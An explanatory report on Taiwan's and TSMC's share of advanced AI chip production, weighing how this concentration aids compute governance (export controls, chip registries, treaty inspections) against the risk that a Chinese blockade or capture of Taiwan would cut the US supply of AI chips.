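# Taiwan's Share of AI Chip Production: How AI Governance Researchers Weigh Leverage Against Fragility

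## How AI chips are made and how much of the work is done in Taiwan

AI chips are processors designed for the enormous numbers of multiplications and additions that make up most of the computation in artificial intelligence. Companies install them by the tens of thousands in data centres to train AI systems and run them for users. Nvidia (the largest designer of these chips), Google and AMD own no fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. For advanced AI chips, that foundry is nearly always the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC does most of its manufacturing in Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims as its territory.

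Researchers call the hardware that trains and runs AI systems "compute". Compute governance means governing AI by monitoring, allocating or restricting access to that hardware. For example, a government might require a licence to ship AI chips to a certain country, or require data centre owners to report very large training runs. Data and algorithms are harder to govern because anyone can copy them. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an economist's study of the supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) credits Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues with the usual list of reasons why chips are easier to govern: they are detectable, excludable (a supplier can refuse them to a buyer) and quantifiable, and very few companies can make them.

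Five organisations produce much of the writing on the subject. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began in Oxford and works only on AI policy. The Institute for Progress is a Washington think tank for science and innovation policy. RAND is a much older and larger research organisation that does a good deal of its work for the US government. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a national security think tank that takes no institutional positions, so its papers give only their authors' views.

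Saif Khan and Lennart Heim are two names that come up often. At CSET, Khan mapped the chip industry component by component in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) to find where the United States and its allies have the most leverage. He later worked on technology policy in the Biden administration. Heim worked on compute governance at GovAI and then at RAND.

### One chip, from California to a data centre

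Rubin, Nvidia's current top AI processor, starts as a design at Nvidia, which is based in Santa Clara, California. Engineers use specialised software to lay out billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Three firms hold 74 percent of the market for that software. Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, put American companies' share of chip design at 51 percent of revenue and their share of design software and licensed building blocks at 68 percent.

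Nvidia then sends the design to TSMC, which makes Rubin with a process it calls 3 nanometre, or 3 nm. Engineers call each such generation of manufacturing a node. OECD's *The chip landscape* explains that node names stopped matching physical dimensions at around 14 to 16 nm and are now partly marketing, so no part of a 3 nm chip has to measure three nanometres. A smaller number still means a newer process that fits more transistors in the same space.

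Fabrication begins with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. TSMC coats the wafer with a light-sensitive material, projects the pattern of one layer onto it, and etches material away or adds it where the pattern requires. It repeats this for each layer over a few months. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that produce it. BCG and SIA's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), a report by a consultancy and the American chip industry's trade association, describes how they work. A laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and the vapour gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Mirrors carry that light to the wafer through a vacuum, because air would absorb it. Each machine has about 100,000 parts from more than 5,000 suppliers, and no fab can make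 chips at 5 nm or below without one.

The processed wafer holds dozens of dies, the small rectangles that will become processors. Nvidia's are unusually large. Patel, Lee and Koch (2025), in *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, give close to 800 square millimetres for an Nvidia die, compared with roughly 100 for the phone and computer dies that made up most of the early output of TSMC's new Arizona fab. Large dies are harder to make because a single flaw can spoil the whole die. Patel and colleagues place production of the big Nvidia dies in Tainan, in southern Taiwan. They were writing about the 4 nm generation, but Rubin's 3 nm wafers also had to come from Taiwan because, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), the Arizona fab was making 4 nm chips in May 2026.

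An AI processor die computes faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data, so AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a vertical stack of memory dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all HBM. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean and do most of this work in South Korea, and Micron is American.

The memory then has to sit right beside the processor. TSMC joins the two in a step called advanced packaging, and its main process for this is CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. TSMC places processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin slab of silicon full of fine wiring, then mounts the slab on a base that connects it to a circuit board. Nearly every major AI chip depends on CoWoS. Most of TSMC's packaging plants are in Taiwan, near its fabs. IDC's *Foundry 2.0* (2026) gives TSMC's monthly targets as 165,000 wafers at 3 nm and 125,000 wafers through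 CoWoS.

Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese firms with factories in several countries, mount the finished chips in servers. The servers go to data centres, a large share of which are American-owned. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it for AI, while chip production could not keep up with their orders.

Taiwan thus fabricates Rubin's processor dies and also does the packaging. Its role in chipmaking is partly the result of a plan. According to Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, Taiwanese officials in the 1970s judged that they could not compete across the whole electronics industry and chose to focus on precise manufacturing. A government institute licensed chip technology from the American firm RCA and trained engineers on it. In 1987 Morris Chang, who had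 spent decades at Texas Instruments, founded TSMC. Its promise to make other companies' chips and sell none of its own was new in the industry, and it let customers hand over their designs without helping a competitor. Public money also helped. BCG and SIA estimated in 2021 that Taiwan's incentives covered 25 to 30 percent of the cost of building a new fab and running it for ten years, compared with 10 to 15 percent in the United States and Europe.

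### What the share figures count

Writers on this subject put TSMC's or Taiwan's share anywhere from 44 to 92 percent, often without saying what the percentage measures. TrendForce, a market research firm in Taipei, ranks the foundries by revenue each quarter, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports the latest result. The table lists this figure with four other measures that are easily confused with it.

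| What the figure counts | Latest value | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's share of all foundry revenue | 72.5% | April to June 2026 | Focus Taiwan |
| TSMC's share of "the most advanced chips" | roughly 90% | May 2026 | CNAS |
| Taiwan's share of advanced manufacturing capacity, node not stated | over 90% | December 2025 | Patel and colleagues |
| Taiwan's share of logic capacity below 20 nm | at most 56% | September 2025 | calculated from OECD |
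| TSMC's share of the advanced packaging that AI chips need | about 90% | 2025 | Akimitsu |

The revenue share is the best documented of these measures but the least informative about AI. It counts every chip that foundries sell, including cheap power controllers made on decades-old processes, but excludes chips that a company like Intel makes for itself. *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same ranking, puts TSMC's revenue for the quarter at nearly $40.2 billion, with Samsung a distant second at 5.9 percent of the market and China's SMIC just behind at 5.4 percent. IDC, another research firm, expected TSMC's share to reach only 44 percent in 2026 because it uses a wider market that includes companies making their own non-memory chips.

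The evidence for TSMC's share of the most advanced chips is surprisingly thin. CNAS takes its "roughly 90 percent" from an October 2024 magazine article. Klingler-Vidra writes "more than 90%" and gives no source. Neither defines "most advanced", and the definition can matter a great deal. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, two quarters before TSMC's first was due. Those chips were for laptops and phones, though. The leading AI chips of 2026 use TSMC's 3 nm process, and TSMC's share of those is probably close to 90 percent and may be higher.

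Taiwan's share of advanced capacity depends on which processes count as advanced. Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* cites TrendForce data in which Taiwan has 68 percent of world capacity at 16/14 nm and below, and 80 percent if only processes that use EUV machines are counted. The OECD, using a 20 nm cutoff, counted capacity for 1.55 million wafers a month in Taiwan, 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China. These total 2.78 million, so Taiwan has at most 56 percent of the world total, though the OECD warns that its data are incomplete. The 20 nm cutoff includes a lot of capacity that nobody would use for a new AI chip, so the stricter figures are the relevant ones here, although their definitions are the vaguest.

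Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity for making logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) below 10 nm in 2019, according to a widely cited figure. BCG and SIA published it in April 2021, in a chart of fab capacity by region that used data from the industry association SEMI. South Korea had the other 8 percent. Logic capacity below 10 nm was only 2 percent of the world's capacity for chips of every kind, and the cut-off fell just below the 10 nm process that Intel was then using in the United States.

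Writers soon dropped the qualifications on the 92 percent figure, which was Taiwan's share of leading-edge factory capacity in 2019. A June 2021 editorial in the Taipei Times (2021) said the world relied on Taiwan for 92 percent of leading-edge chips, treating a share of capacity as a share of products. Akimitsu lists the same 92 percent among market figures for 2025 and credits it to CSET and Khan. But BCG and SIA had already replaced their own number in a 2024 report, in which Varadarajan and colleagues used the same measure and found 69 percent in Taiwan and 31 percent in South Korea for 2022.

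Forecasters expect Taiwan's share to fall further, but at different speeds. Varadarajan and colleagues forecast that Taiwan will have 47 percent of capacity below 10 nm in 2032, while the United States will rise from zero to 28 percent. TrendForce, which defines advanced capacity more broadly, expects Taiwan's share to fall from 71 percent in 2021 to 58 percent in 2030, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030*. These forecasts depend largely on fabs that companies had announced but not yet finished.

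TSMC's 90 percent share of packaging covers only the step that joins processor and memory in an AI chip. Taiwan and mainland China together have nearly 60 percent of the world's capacity for assembling, testing and packaging chips in general, and much of that work is simple and pays poorly.

### One company and one island

Some of these figures measure company concentration, which is how much production a few firms control, wherever their factories are. Others measure geographic concentration, which is how much production happens in one place, whoever owns the factories. The two nearly coincide at present because more than 90 percent of TSMC's total capacity is in Taiwan, so people confuse them.

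TSMC's fab in Phoenix, Arizona, shows why Taiwan's share of advanced chip production should not be confused with TSMC's. If Nvidia moved an order for 4 nm wafers from Tainan to Phoenix, Taiwan's share would fall, and an earthquake in Tainan would no longer disrupt that order. TSMC's share would stay the same, because the same company would fill the order. This would also be true of orders moved to any further fab on the site, including those that TSMC will build with the additional $100 billion reported in Digital Journal's *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC to invest another $100bn in Arizona fabs* (2026). If Nvidia gave the order to Samsung in South Korea instead, both Taiwan's share and TSMC's would fall.

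Revenue shares do not show this difference. TSMC's 72.5 percent includes any revenue from Arizona, so the figure would not change if the company moved half its production overseas. *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a book that Taiwan's government promotes, gives the island "over 78%" of the foundry market. Adding smaller Taiwanese foundries, such as UMC, to TSMC would produce about the same share, so this figure may also be based on where companies are from rather than where their factories are.

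Because TSMC makes nearly all AI chips, governments can more easily track who buys them or keep them from particular buyers. Governments that worry about losing the supply altogether care more about where TSMC's fabs are. For now, both the control and the risk come from depending on TSMC and Taiwan, so it is unclear whether this dependence helps AI governance or endangers it.

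## Why a concentrated supply chain makes AI easier to govern

The idea that governments can control AI through its few chipmakers predates ChatGPT and began as an argument about China. In January 2021, Khan published his map of the chip industry and a policy brief on how to use it.

### Khan's plan to keep China dependent

Khan (2021) argues in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* that the United States and its allies should keep China dependent on imported advanced chips and keep the production of those chips in allied democracies.

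As long as China imports its best chips, the countries that make them can set conditions on sales. They can refuse to supply the Chinese military or a surveillance programme and still sell to ordinary Chinese companies. They would lose that leverage if China made its own. China was spending about $15 billion a year on subsidies to become self-sufficient, but of an initial $12.7 billion, 82 percent went to fabs and chip designers and only 8 percent to chipmaking tools and materials. Khan concluded that Chinese fabs would still need foreign tools. Those tools were a chokepoint, meaning a necessary input with so few suppliers that they could withhold it.

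Khan wanted to control chipmaking tools first, above all the lithography machines that project patterns onto wafers. Each type of machine serves a particular range of nodes, so governments can block advanced fabs and leave older ones alone. The machines are also hard to smuggle because they fill rooms, break easily, and are usually installed with the manufacturer's help. He knew of no case in which anyone in China had diverted one to a forbidden fab. A country without the tools for 16 nm and below would have to use older chips, which by his estimate cost five times as much as 5 nm chips for the same work.

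Design software came next, mostly as a backup. If the controls on tools failed, the United States could stop selling the software to Chinese chip designers. Khan was wary of this because the designers could pirate the software and American software firms could lose sales.

He gave controls on the chips themselves the lowest priority and wanted them to be narrow. Private Chinese buyers were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, far more than the Chinese state spent on subsidies, and that money funded the allies' lead. He proposed that sellers of AI chips report who bought them and how many, so that governments could restrict any buyer found to be developing AI unsafely. In October 2022, Washington instead restricted tools and AI chips together, and it barred the chips to Chinese organisations in general.

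Khan counted Taiwan among the allies that hold the chokepoints, along with Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Britain and Germany. Only companies from Taiwan, South Korea and the United States ran fabs that could make chips at 10 nm or below. Taiwan was also one of a few suppliers of photomasks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of a chip. Khan wanted these governments to form a new group and agree on common export rules.

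Khan also warned in the same brief that if a crisis cut Nvidia and AMD off from foreign foundries, such firms would "entirely lose the ability to produce the most advanced chips". He did not say what kind of crisis. He wanted the government to subsidise fabs in the United States, and he welcomed TSMC's plan for a small one there. He also expected the controls on tools to help, because fabs that China could not build would be built in allied countries instead. But Taiwan was one of those countries, so the controls could have put more of the world's production on the island.

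### Four properties of chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) broadened this argument from China to AI in general. Several of its nineteen authors are from GovAI or OpenAI. The paper is the source of the usual four reasons for governing AI through chips, and it explains how each one works.

Compute is detectable because large AI systems need large buildings and a lot of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, once a large one, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Data centres of this kind are visible in satellite images. However, an owner could put one underground, and the images don't show what the computers inside are doing.

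Computing power is excludable because whoever has a chip can keep others from using it. Algorithms are harder to restrict. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

Computing power is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up how fast they are. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second. If real training reaches 30 percent of that, as Sastry and colleagues assume, 20,000 H100s would need about 39 days to perform the estimated 2 × 10^25 operations used to train GPT-4. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has can therefore estimate the most computation it could have used for training in a given time.

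The remaining property is supply chain concentration, which at the time extended to design as well as fabrication: Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data centre GPUs. Sastry and colleagues say that this strengthens the other three properties, and their proposals show how:

- **Detecting chips:** A state might hide a data centre, but it would find it much harder to build a secret fab anywhere near the state of the art. If regulators record the chips as they leave the known fabs, they know about them before anyone can hide them.
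- **Counting chips:** The same records give a total for the world. The paper suggests an international registry in which manufacturers, sellers and resellers report every transfer of an AI chip.
- **Excluding buyers:** A refusal has little effect if the buyer can go to someone else. With so few producers, a handful of countries can decide which others receive advanced chips.

Some steps in the chip supply chain have only one manufacturer, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59. Controls on AI chips would also leave most of the chip industry unaffected, because by one estimate fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips made in 2022 were high-end AI chips for data centres.

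The paper has a long section on the risks and limits of compute governance. Governments could use the information they collect about computing to spy on people, or they could leak commercial secrets. A body that decides who gets compute would have a great deal of power and might abuse it. Compute governance could also stop working. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability, and some specialised models never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than a hundredth of the computation of GPT-4. Buyers who cannot get chips legally will try to smuggle them, and restrictions give China more reason to build its own supply chain.

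The paper does not discuss what would happen if Taiwan's fabs stopped. It comes closest when it says that the concentration of the supply chain could change over time, and when it lists, as a question for future research, how countries caught between the great powers will respond. This omission matters because one of the facts the paper counts in favour of compute governance would make such a loss worse. The paper describes the chip supply as inelastic, meaning that new producers face high barriers and existing ones cannot quickly make more. This helps a government that wants to deny chips to a buyer, since the buyer cannot easily find another supplier. If TSMC's fabs stopped, no buyer could easily replace the lost supply.

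### How Washington reaches factories abroad

ASML and TSMC are based outside the United States, but both follow many US export rules. Heim explained why in an interview, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). ASML's machines contain American lasers and run on American software, so the US government could have told the American suppliers to stop shipping if the Dutch government had refused to go along with the controls.

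America's foreign direct product rule lets the US government require a licence for a chip made abroad if the fab used American tools or software. In 2020 the government applied an expanded version to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, and TSMC complied. Khan took this as evidence that the rule works, since no advanced fab could operate without American equipment. He still wanted the government to use it sparingly, because it imposes American policy on allies and is hard to enforce.

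Heim was more confident about the controls on chipmaking tools than about those on chips, which he called "more debatable", partly because chips are hard to define in a regulation. The 2022 rule covered chips that were both fast at computing and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia lowered the data transfer rate to about 400 gigabytes a second, kept the computing speed, and went on selling to China. Heim thought this made training 10 percent less efficient, or 30 percent at most, and that a determined developer would accept the loss. The US government tightened the rule in October 2023. A lower threshold based on computing speed alone would also have closed the gap, but it would have covered gaming hardware and, within a few years, ordinary laptops.

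Chipmaking tools have less of this problem. ASML's engineers also stay at the fab to keep the machines running, so a stolen machine would be of little use without them. Heim also saw the controls on tools as a condition for the other controls, because cutting China off from AI chips achieves little if China can make its own. As long as it can't, there is still something to negotiate about.

Some doubted that the controls preserved this dependence. In 2023 a Huawei phone turned out to contain a 7 nm chip made in China, and critics said the controls were speeding up the push for chip independence that they were supposed to prevent. Others replied that China had been pursuing independence long before October 2022. Sastry and colleagues report both views without choosing between them. The two sides disagree about how much the controls increased China's effort, which is difficult to measure. Any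 effect of the controls on China's incentive to attack Taiwan would be in addition to any effect on that effort.

### Inspecting fabs to verify a treaty

Export controls need only the consent of the supplying countries. A more ambitious use of the supply chain is to check that rivals are keeping an agreement about AI. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how the United States and China could do this if neither trusted the other and both were willing to spend billions on cheating.

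Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than look for secret data centres. A state could split a training run between many small sites, and AI chips are easy to hide among other computers, but new AI chips come from fewer than 20 fabs. Inspectors would register the chips there and follow them to declared data centres. They would then return to count random samples, with cameras to keep anyone from moving chips between visits. None of this needs new technology. Chips that report their own location would make the inspections less intrusive, but Scher and Thiergart thought secure ones were at least two years away. The bigger difficulty is that millions of AI chips were already in use and nobody had kept track of them.

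Other proposals give the inspectors more to do at the fab. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that they check new chips for any control hardware the parties have agreed on. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds limits on the number and design of chips a fab may make. It also covers closing fabs, which other countries could confirm from satellite images and electricity use. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would stop AI chip production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor.

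*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) goes furthest, arguing that governments could halt AI chip production worldwide as a last resort because there are so few fabs, packaging plants, memory makers and suppliers of EUV machines. A fab for such chips is currently too large and complex to build in secret. If smaller amounts of compute became dangerous, inspectors would start to miss hidden data centres before they missed hidden fabs.

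These proposals rely on production being easy to stop, which is an advantage for their purpose. People who call the supply chain fragile worry about the same thing, because a war could stop the fabs without governments choosing to stop them. Many of the fabs are also in Taiwan, which China claims, so a treaty between Washington and Beijing would have to settle who lets the inspectors in.

### How long the concentration will last

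In the 2023 interview, Heim called excludability and quantifiability "fundamental features" of compute, because a chip will always be a physical object that someone can count and lock up. He described the concentrated supply chain as only a "state of affairs" that could change, although he did not expect it to change soon.

Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that there is limited time to use concentrated chip manufacturing for governance. He reviewed 20 ways of building monitoring or enforcement into hardware and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed, such as a chip that keeps a tamper-resistant count of its own computations. He cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips. If the work had started in April 2026, when the paper appeared,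 it would finish between late 2031 and early 2034. Ansari expects manufacturing to stay concentrated enough to make this possible for about as long as the work would take, and that period has already begun.

His warning about the slow pace of the hardware is convincing, but how long the period lasts depends on whether production spreads to other companies or only to other countries. The forecasts that give Taiwan less than half of advanced capacity by 2032 are about the location of fabs. If TSMC owns many of the new American fabs, a regulator who wants a mechanism in every chip will still deal largely with the same company. The period would end sooner if Chinese firms learned to make competitive AI chips in large numbers, because they could leave the mechanism out. The inspections that Scher and Thiergart propose need no new hardware, so they could start while production is still concentrated.

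### The dies that reached Huawei

Export controls also assume that sellers know who their customers are. Ansari points out that the controls themselves don't show where a chip goes after it is sold. In 2024, TSMC learned that chips it had made had reached Huawei, four years after it stopped supplying the company.

In October of that year, TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's AI processors, and found a die made by TSMC. The die matched a design TSMC had been producing for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC reported the discovery to the US Commerce Department and stopped shipping to Sophgo, which denied doing any business with Huawei.

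Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies. Heim, by then at RAND, estimated nearly three million. Huawei's next processor, the 910C, uses two dies, so two million could make about a million processors if none failed in packaging.

The authorities responded quickly once they knew. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips at 7 nm or below to Chinese customers. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on its trade blacklist and required all foundries to presume that any logic chip at 16/14 nm or below was a restricted AI chip. A foundry could no longer rely on the customer's word to overcome that presumption. Either an approved company had to have designed the chip, or the foundry or an approved packaging firm had to confirm that the finished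 product had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

The Sophgo case counts against the simple argument that a government can see where chips go because one company makes them. TSMC knew how many dies it had made and whom it had sold them to, but it did not know, or did not find out, who would end up with them. A firm that takes products apart discovered where they had gone. A registry like the one Sastry and colleagues propose might have caught the problem earlier, but only if someone had checked that Sophgo still had its chips.

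The case also shows how concentration helps enforcement. Huawei needed an intermediary because it had no comparable foundry to turn to. When the scheme came to light, the US government could close the route with an order to one company. It could then ask a short list of packaging firms to do the checking, which would have been much harder in an industry with fifty foundries.

### Which parts of the argument need Taiwan

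Suppose TSMC moved all its advanced fabs from Taiwan to Arizona, Japan and Germany, but still made nearly all of the world's AI chips. The controls on chipmaking tools would work as before, since the most important tools come from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. The foreign direct product rule would still cover the fabs in Japan and Germany, because they would use American equipment, and American law would apply directly in Arizona. Treaty inspectors would have to visit more countries, but the number of fabs could stay about the same. The rules that followed the Huawei case apply to foundries wherever they are.

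Suppose the fabs stayed in Taiwan but belonged to thirty competing companies, each able to make advanced AI chips. The US government could still withhold tools from all of them, but it would have to watch thirty sets of customers, and a buyer that one company turned away could try another. The registry and the foundry rules would be much harder to run, even though every chip still came from the same island.

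The argument depends on the supply chain having few companies, but almost none of it depends on Taiwan. It also requires the fabs to be in places whose governments cooperate with the controls. Taiwan's government does, but its cooperation would end if China took control of the island, and a treaty that relied on inspecting the fabs there would also be at risk.

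## What AI developers would lose if Taiwan's fabs stopped

The United States has several times as much AI computing power as China, and most of the chips behind that lead come from Taiwan. If Taiwan's fabs stopped, American companies would keep the chips they already have but would get few new ones.

### The American lead in computing power

Heim thinks this lead matters more than whether American AI models are better than Chinese ones. In *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a RAND commentary first published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, he predicted that China would probably match American models within the year. That was probably too early, since the economics blog Noahpinion judged in 2026 that American models were still better, even after strong Chinese releases such as Kimi K3.

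Heim's argument does not depend on that prediction. American companies use only a fraction of their chips to train their leading models, so a country with far fewer chips can still train a good one, but it will struggle to do everything else. Heim compares chips to production lines. A factory with few lines can still make a flagship product, but it can't make many. A country with ten times the compute can run ten times as many AI "virtual employees" in drug discovery, logistics and AI research. In the ChinaTalk interview *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, he added that a chip shortage gets worse over time, because a company with fewer chips runs fewer experiments and serves fewer users, so it earns less and can buy fewer chips for the next round.

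The size of the US lead over China is uncertain. Heim's commentary puts it at "roughly 10 times", but its chart shows the United States with 77 percent of total capacity and China with 12 percent, a ratio of a little over six. The Institute for Progress (IFP) put the lead at five times in October 2025.

In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), IFP also estimated how the lead would grow under different export policies. Washington was then considering sales of the B30A, an Nvidia chip with half the flagship's performance at about half the price. The table shows how much more computing power the United States would gain than China during 2026. It covers new chips only, so the ratios can be much higher than the ratio between the two countries' totals.

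| Policy in 2026 | US gain compared with China's |
|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 31 times |
| No exports, but China smuggles 4% of US chips | 11.2 to 11.7 times |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 3.3 to 4.0 times |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.7 to 2.4 times |
| All US chip companies sell to China in large numbers | from 1.6 times to a Chinese lead of 1.1 times |

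The lower figure in each range assumes that chipmakers cannot expand production, so every chip for China is one fewer for other buyers. That December, IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) revised the first row to 21 to 49 times, depending on how much AI companies use a faster but less precise way of calculating that only the newer chips support.

Neither Heim nor IFP discusses what would happen to the lead if Taiwan's fabs stopped. Heim mentions TSMC because its dies reached Huawei, and IFP notes in a footnote that TSMC makes the vast majority of American-designed AI chips in Taiwan. The lead's dependence on Taiwan is therefore an inference from their figures, though a fairly safe one.

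### A year without Taiwan's chips

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States starts the year with 100 units of compute and China with 20. In a normal year the United States adds 200 units and China adds 10. Suppose also that 90 percent of new American chips come from Taiwan, while all of China's new chips come from its own fabs. If Taiwan's fabs stop on the first day of the year, the United States adds only 20 units, while China still adds 10.

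| Illustration | United States | China | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 100 | 20 | 5 to 1 |
| End of a normal year | 300 | 30 | 10 to 1 |
| End of a year without Taiwan | 120 | 30 | 4 to 1 |
| The same, but China adds nothing either | 120 | 20 | 6 to 1 |

If Taiwan's fabs stopped for a year, the United States would still end that year with more compute than it had at the start, because existing chips would keep working. But its compute would grow less than it otherwise would have, and its lead would shrink slightly instead of doubling.

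The last row drops only the assumption that China's growth does not depend on Taiwan. According to IFP, every Huawei AI chip known to have been taken apart by October 2025 contained TSMC dies and South Korean memory from stockpiles. China also gets American-designed chips, legally or through smugglers, and those come from Taiwan too. If China added no compute, the American lead would grow to 6 to 1. The halt narrows that lead only if China can add more than 4 units on its own.

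China's own production is small. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, estimates that even under generous assumptions, Huawei's 2026 output would provide only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. But if Nvidia lost 90 percent of its production, the same Huawei output would equal 40 percent of what remained.

Using IFP's estimates instead of the invented numbers gives a similar result. In IFP's first scenario, the United States gains the equivalent of about 5.2 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, and China gains 167,000. If the United States lost 90 percent of those chips, its advantage in new compute would fall from 31 times to about 3 times. By this measure, losing Taiwan's fabs for a year would reduce the American advantage slightly more than selling China a quarter of Nvidia's output would.

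### Why other factories could not fill the gap

American AI companies can't get enough chips even with Taiwan's fabs running. CNAS reported in May 2026 that use of TSMC's 3 nm lines had risen from about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025 to 100 percent or more, partly because TSMC was putting off maintenance. Customers had booked all its 2 nm capacity through 2028, and they had booked the entire output of a planned Arizona fab before construction began. TSMC reportedly turned down requests for more capacity from Nvidia and Broadcom, which designs chips for Google.

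CNAS describes the obstacles to adding capacity when demand is high. The same obstacles would apply if Taiwan's fabs stopped, a case CNAS does not consider. A new fab takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. Much of that time goes into the clean rooms, where a speck of dust can ruin a chip.

Chipmakers are also slow to start building. During the pandemic, customers placed duplicate orders to make sure they got enough chips. Manufacturers expanded to meet demand that turned out not to exist, and lost money. TSMC and the big memory makers then invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had come out. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said he was "very nervous" about whether the demand for AI was real. The lower investment limits how many AI chips anyone can make now.

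Memory is also scarce, and the head of SK Hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030. The shortage would probably matter less if Taiwan's fabs stopped, because there would be far fewer processors to attach memory to.

Samsung and Intel are the obvious replacements for TSMC, but moving to them would take time because chip companies tailor their designs to one foundry's process. Both companies also depend on Taiwan. Intel has TSMC make parts of some of its products, and by some accounts neither company's fabs could keep working without Taiwanese inputs, which would take years to replace. If that is right, the illustration's 10 percent share of new chips for the United States is too high, and Khan's 2021 warning about Nvidia and AMD losing their foreign foundries applies to Intel as well.

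### RAND's exercise

*Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise, or structured role-play, that RAND ran to see how Americans would respond to losing Taiwan's chips. Players from the executive branch, Congress and industries that use chips formed three separate teams. RAND's staff decided what China, Taiwan and the rest of the world did. The rules excluded war because the researchers wanted to study economic and diplomatic choices.

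Both scenarios begin in 2025 with a Chinese "quarantine" of Taiwan. Chinese forces inspect all cargo and let most of it through, but forbid Taiwan to export high-end chips to the United States. China demands unification.

In the peaceful scenario, Taiwan gave in after a year. China took over TSMC's fabs without interrupting production and gained over 90 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips. Skilled Taiwanese workers began to leave. The government teams wanted strong measures to protect American designs and limit trade with TSMC. The industry team wanted to carry on as before and saw the US government as the bigger risk to business.

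In the contested scenario, Taiwan refused either to unify with China or to fight. It stopped exporting high-end chips to everyone, hoping to satisfy China without singling out the United States. China responded by cutting off nearly all of Taiwan's fuel imports, and the island's chip production fell to zero. Taiwan threatened to destroy its fabs if China invaded. This time the industry team agreed with the government teams and asked Washington to ration the remaining chips.

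Most players had not known how much depended on Taiwan, and their first request was often for more analysis. Some proposed stockpiling chips or recycling old ones. Martin and colleagues reject both ideas because companies design advanced chips for particular products, so there is no general-purpose chip to stockpile. They estimate that the United States and its allies would need two to five years to build enough fabs to replace Taiwan's output, and they say even this assumes optimistic conditions for equipment, permits and workers. With war ruled out, the United States could either accept China's demands or face years of economic depression.

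The exercise is good evidence that officials were unprepared in 2022, when it took place, but weaker evidence about what would happen in a real crisis. Nobody played China, so the exercise could not test how long Beijing would tolerate the damage to its own economy, which Martin and colleagues regard as perhaps the most important question. They also did not model the economy in detail, so the depression is their judgement rather than a result of the exercise. The two-to-five-year estimate predates ChatGPT, and there is now far more AI chip production to replace.

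### Blockade, destruction and capture

A blockade could stop Taiwan's chip production without damaging the fabs, because they need a lot of electricity and Taiwan imports most of its energy. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, based an exercise called Energy Siege on this weakness. Unlike RAND's game, Energy Siege had a team for China, as well as teams for Taiwan, the United States, Japan and other partners (FDD, 2025).

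Production could resume once fuel was available again, though new chips would take months to arrive. The prospect of a quick recovery could also discourage companies from building replacement fabs. A company that spent billions on a new fab during a blockade would risk TSMC resuming production before the fab opened.

A blockade would also give China something to bargain with. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on a forum for AI forecasting and safety, suggests that Washington might agree to loosen export controls to end a blockade, or even give China access to TSMC's or ASML's technology. American leaders who did not yet think advanced AI was important might consider this a minor concession. Such a deal would restore the United States' chip supply but reduce its leverage over China's access to chips.

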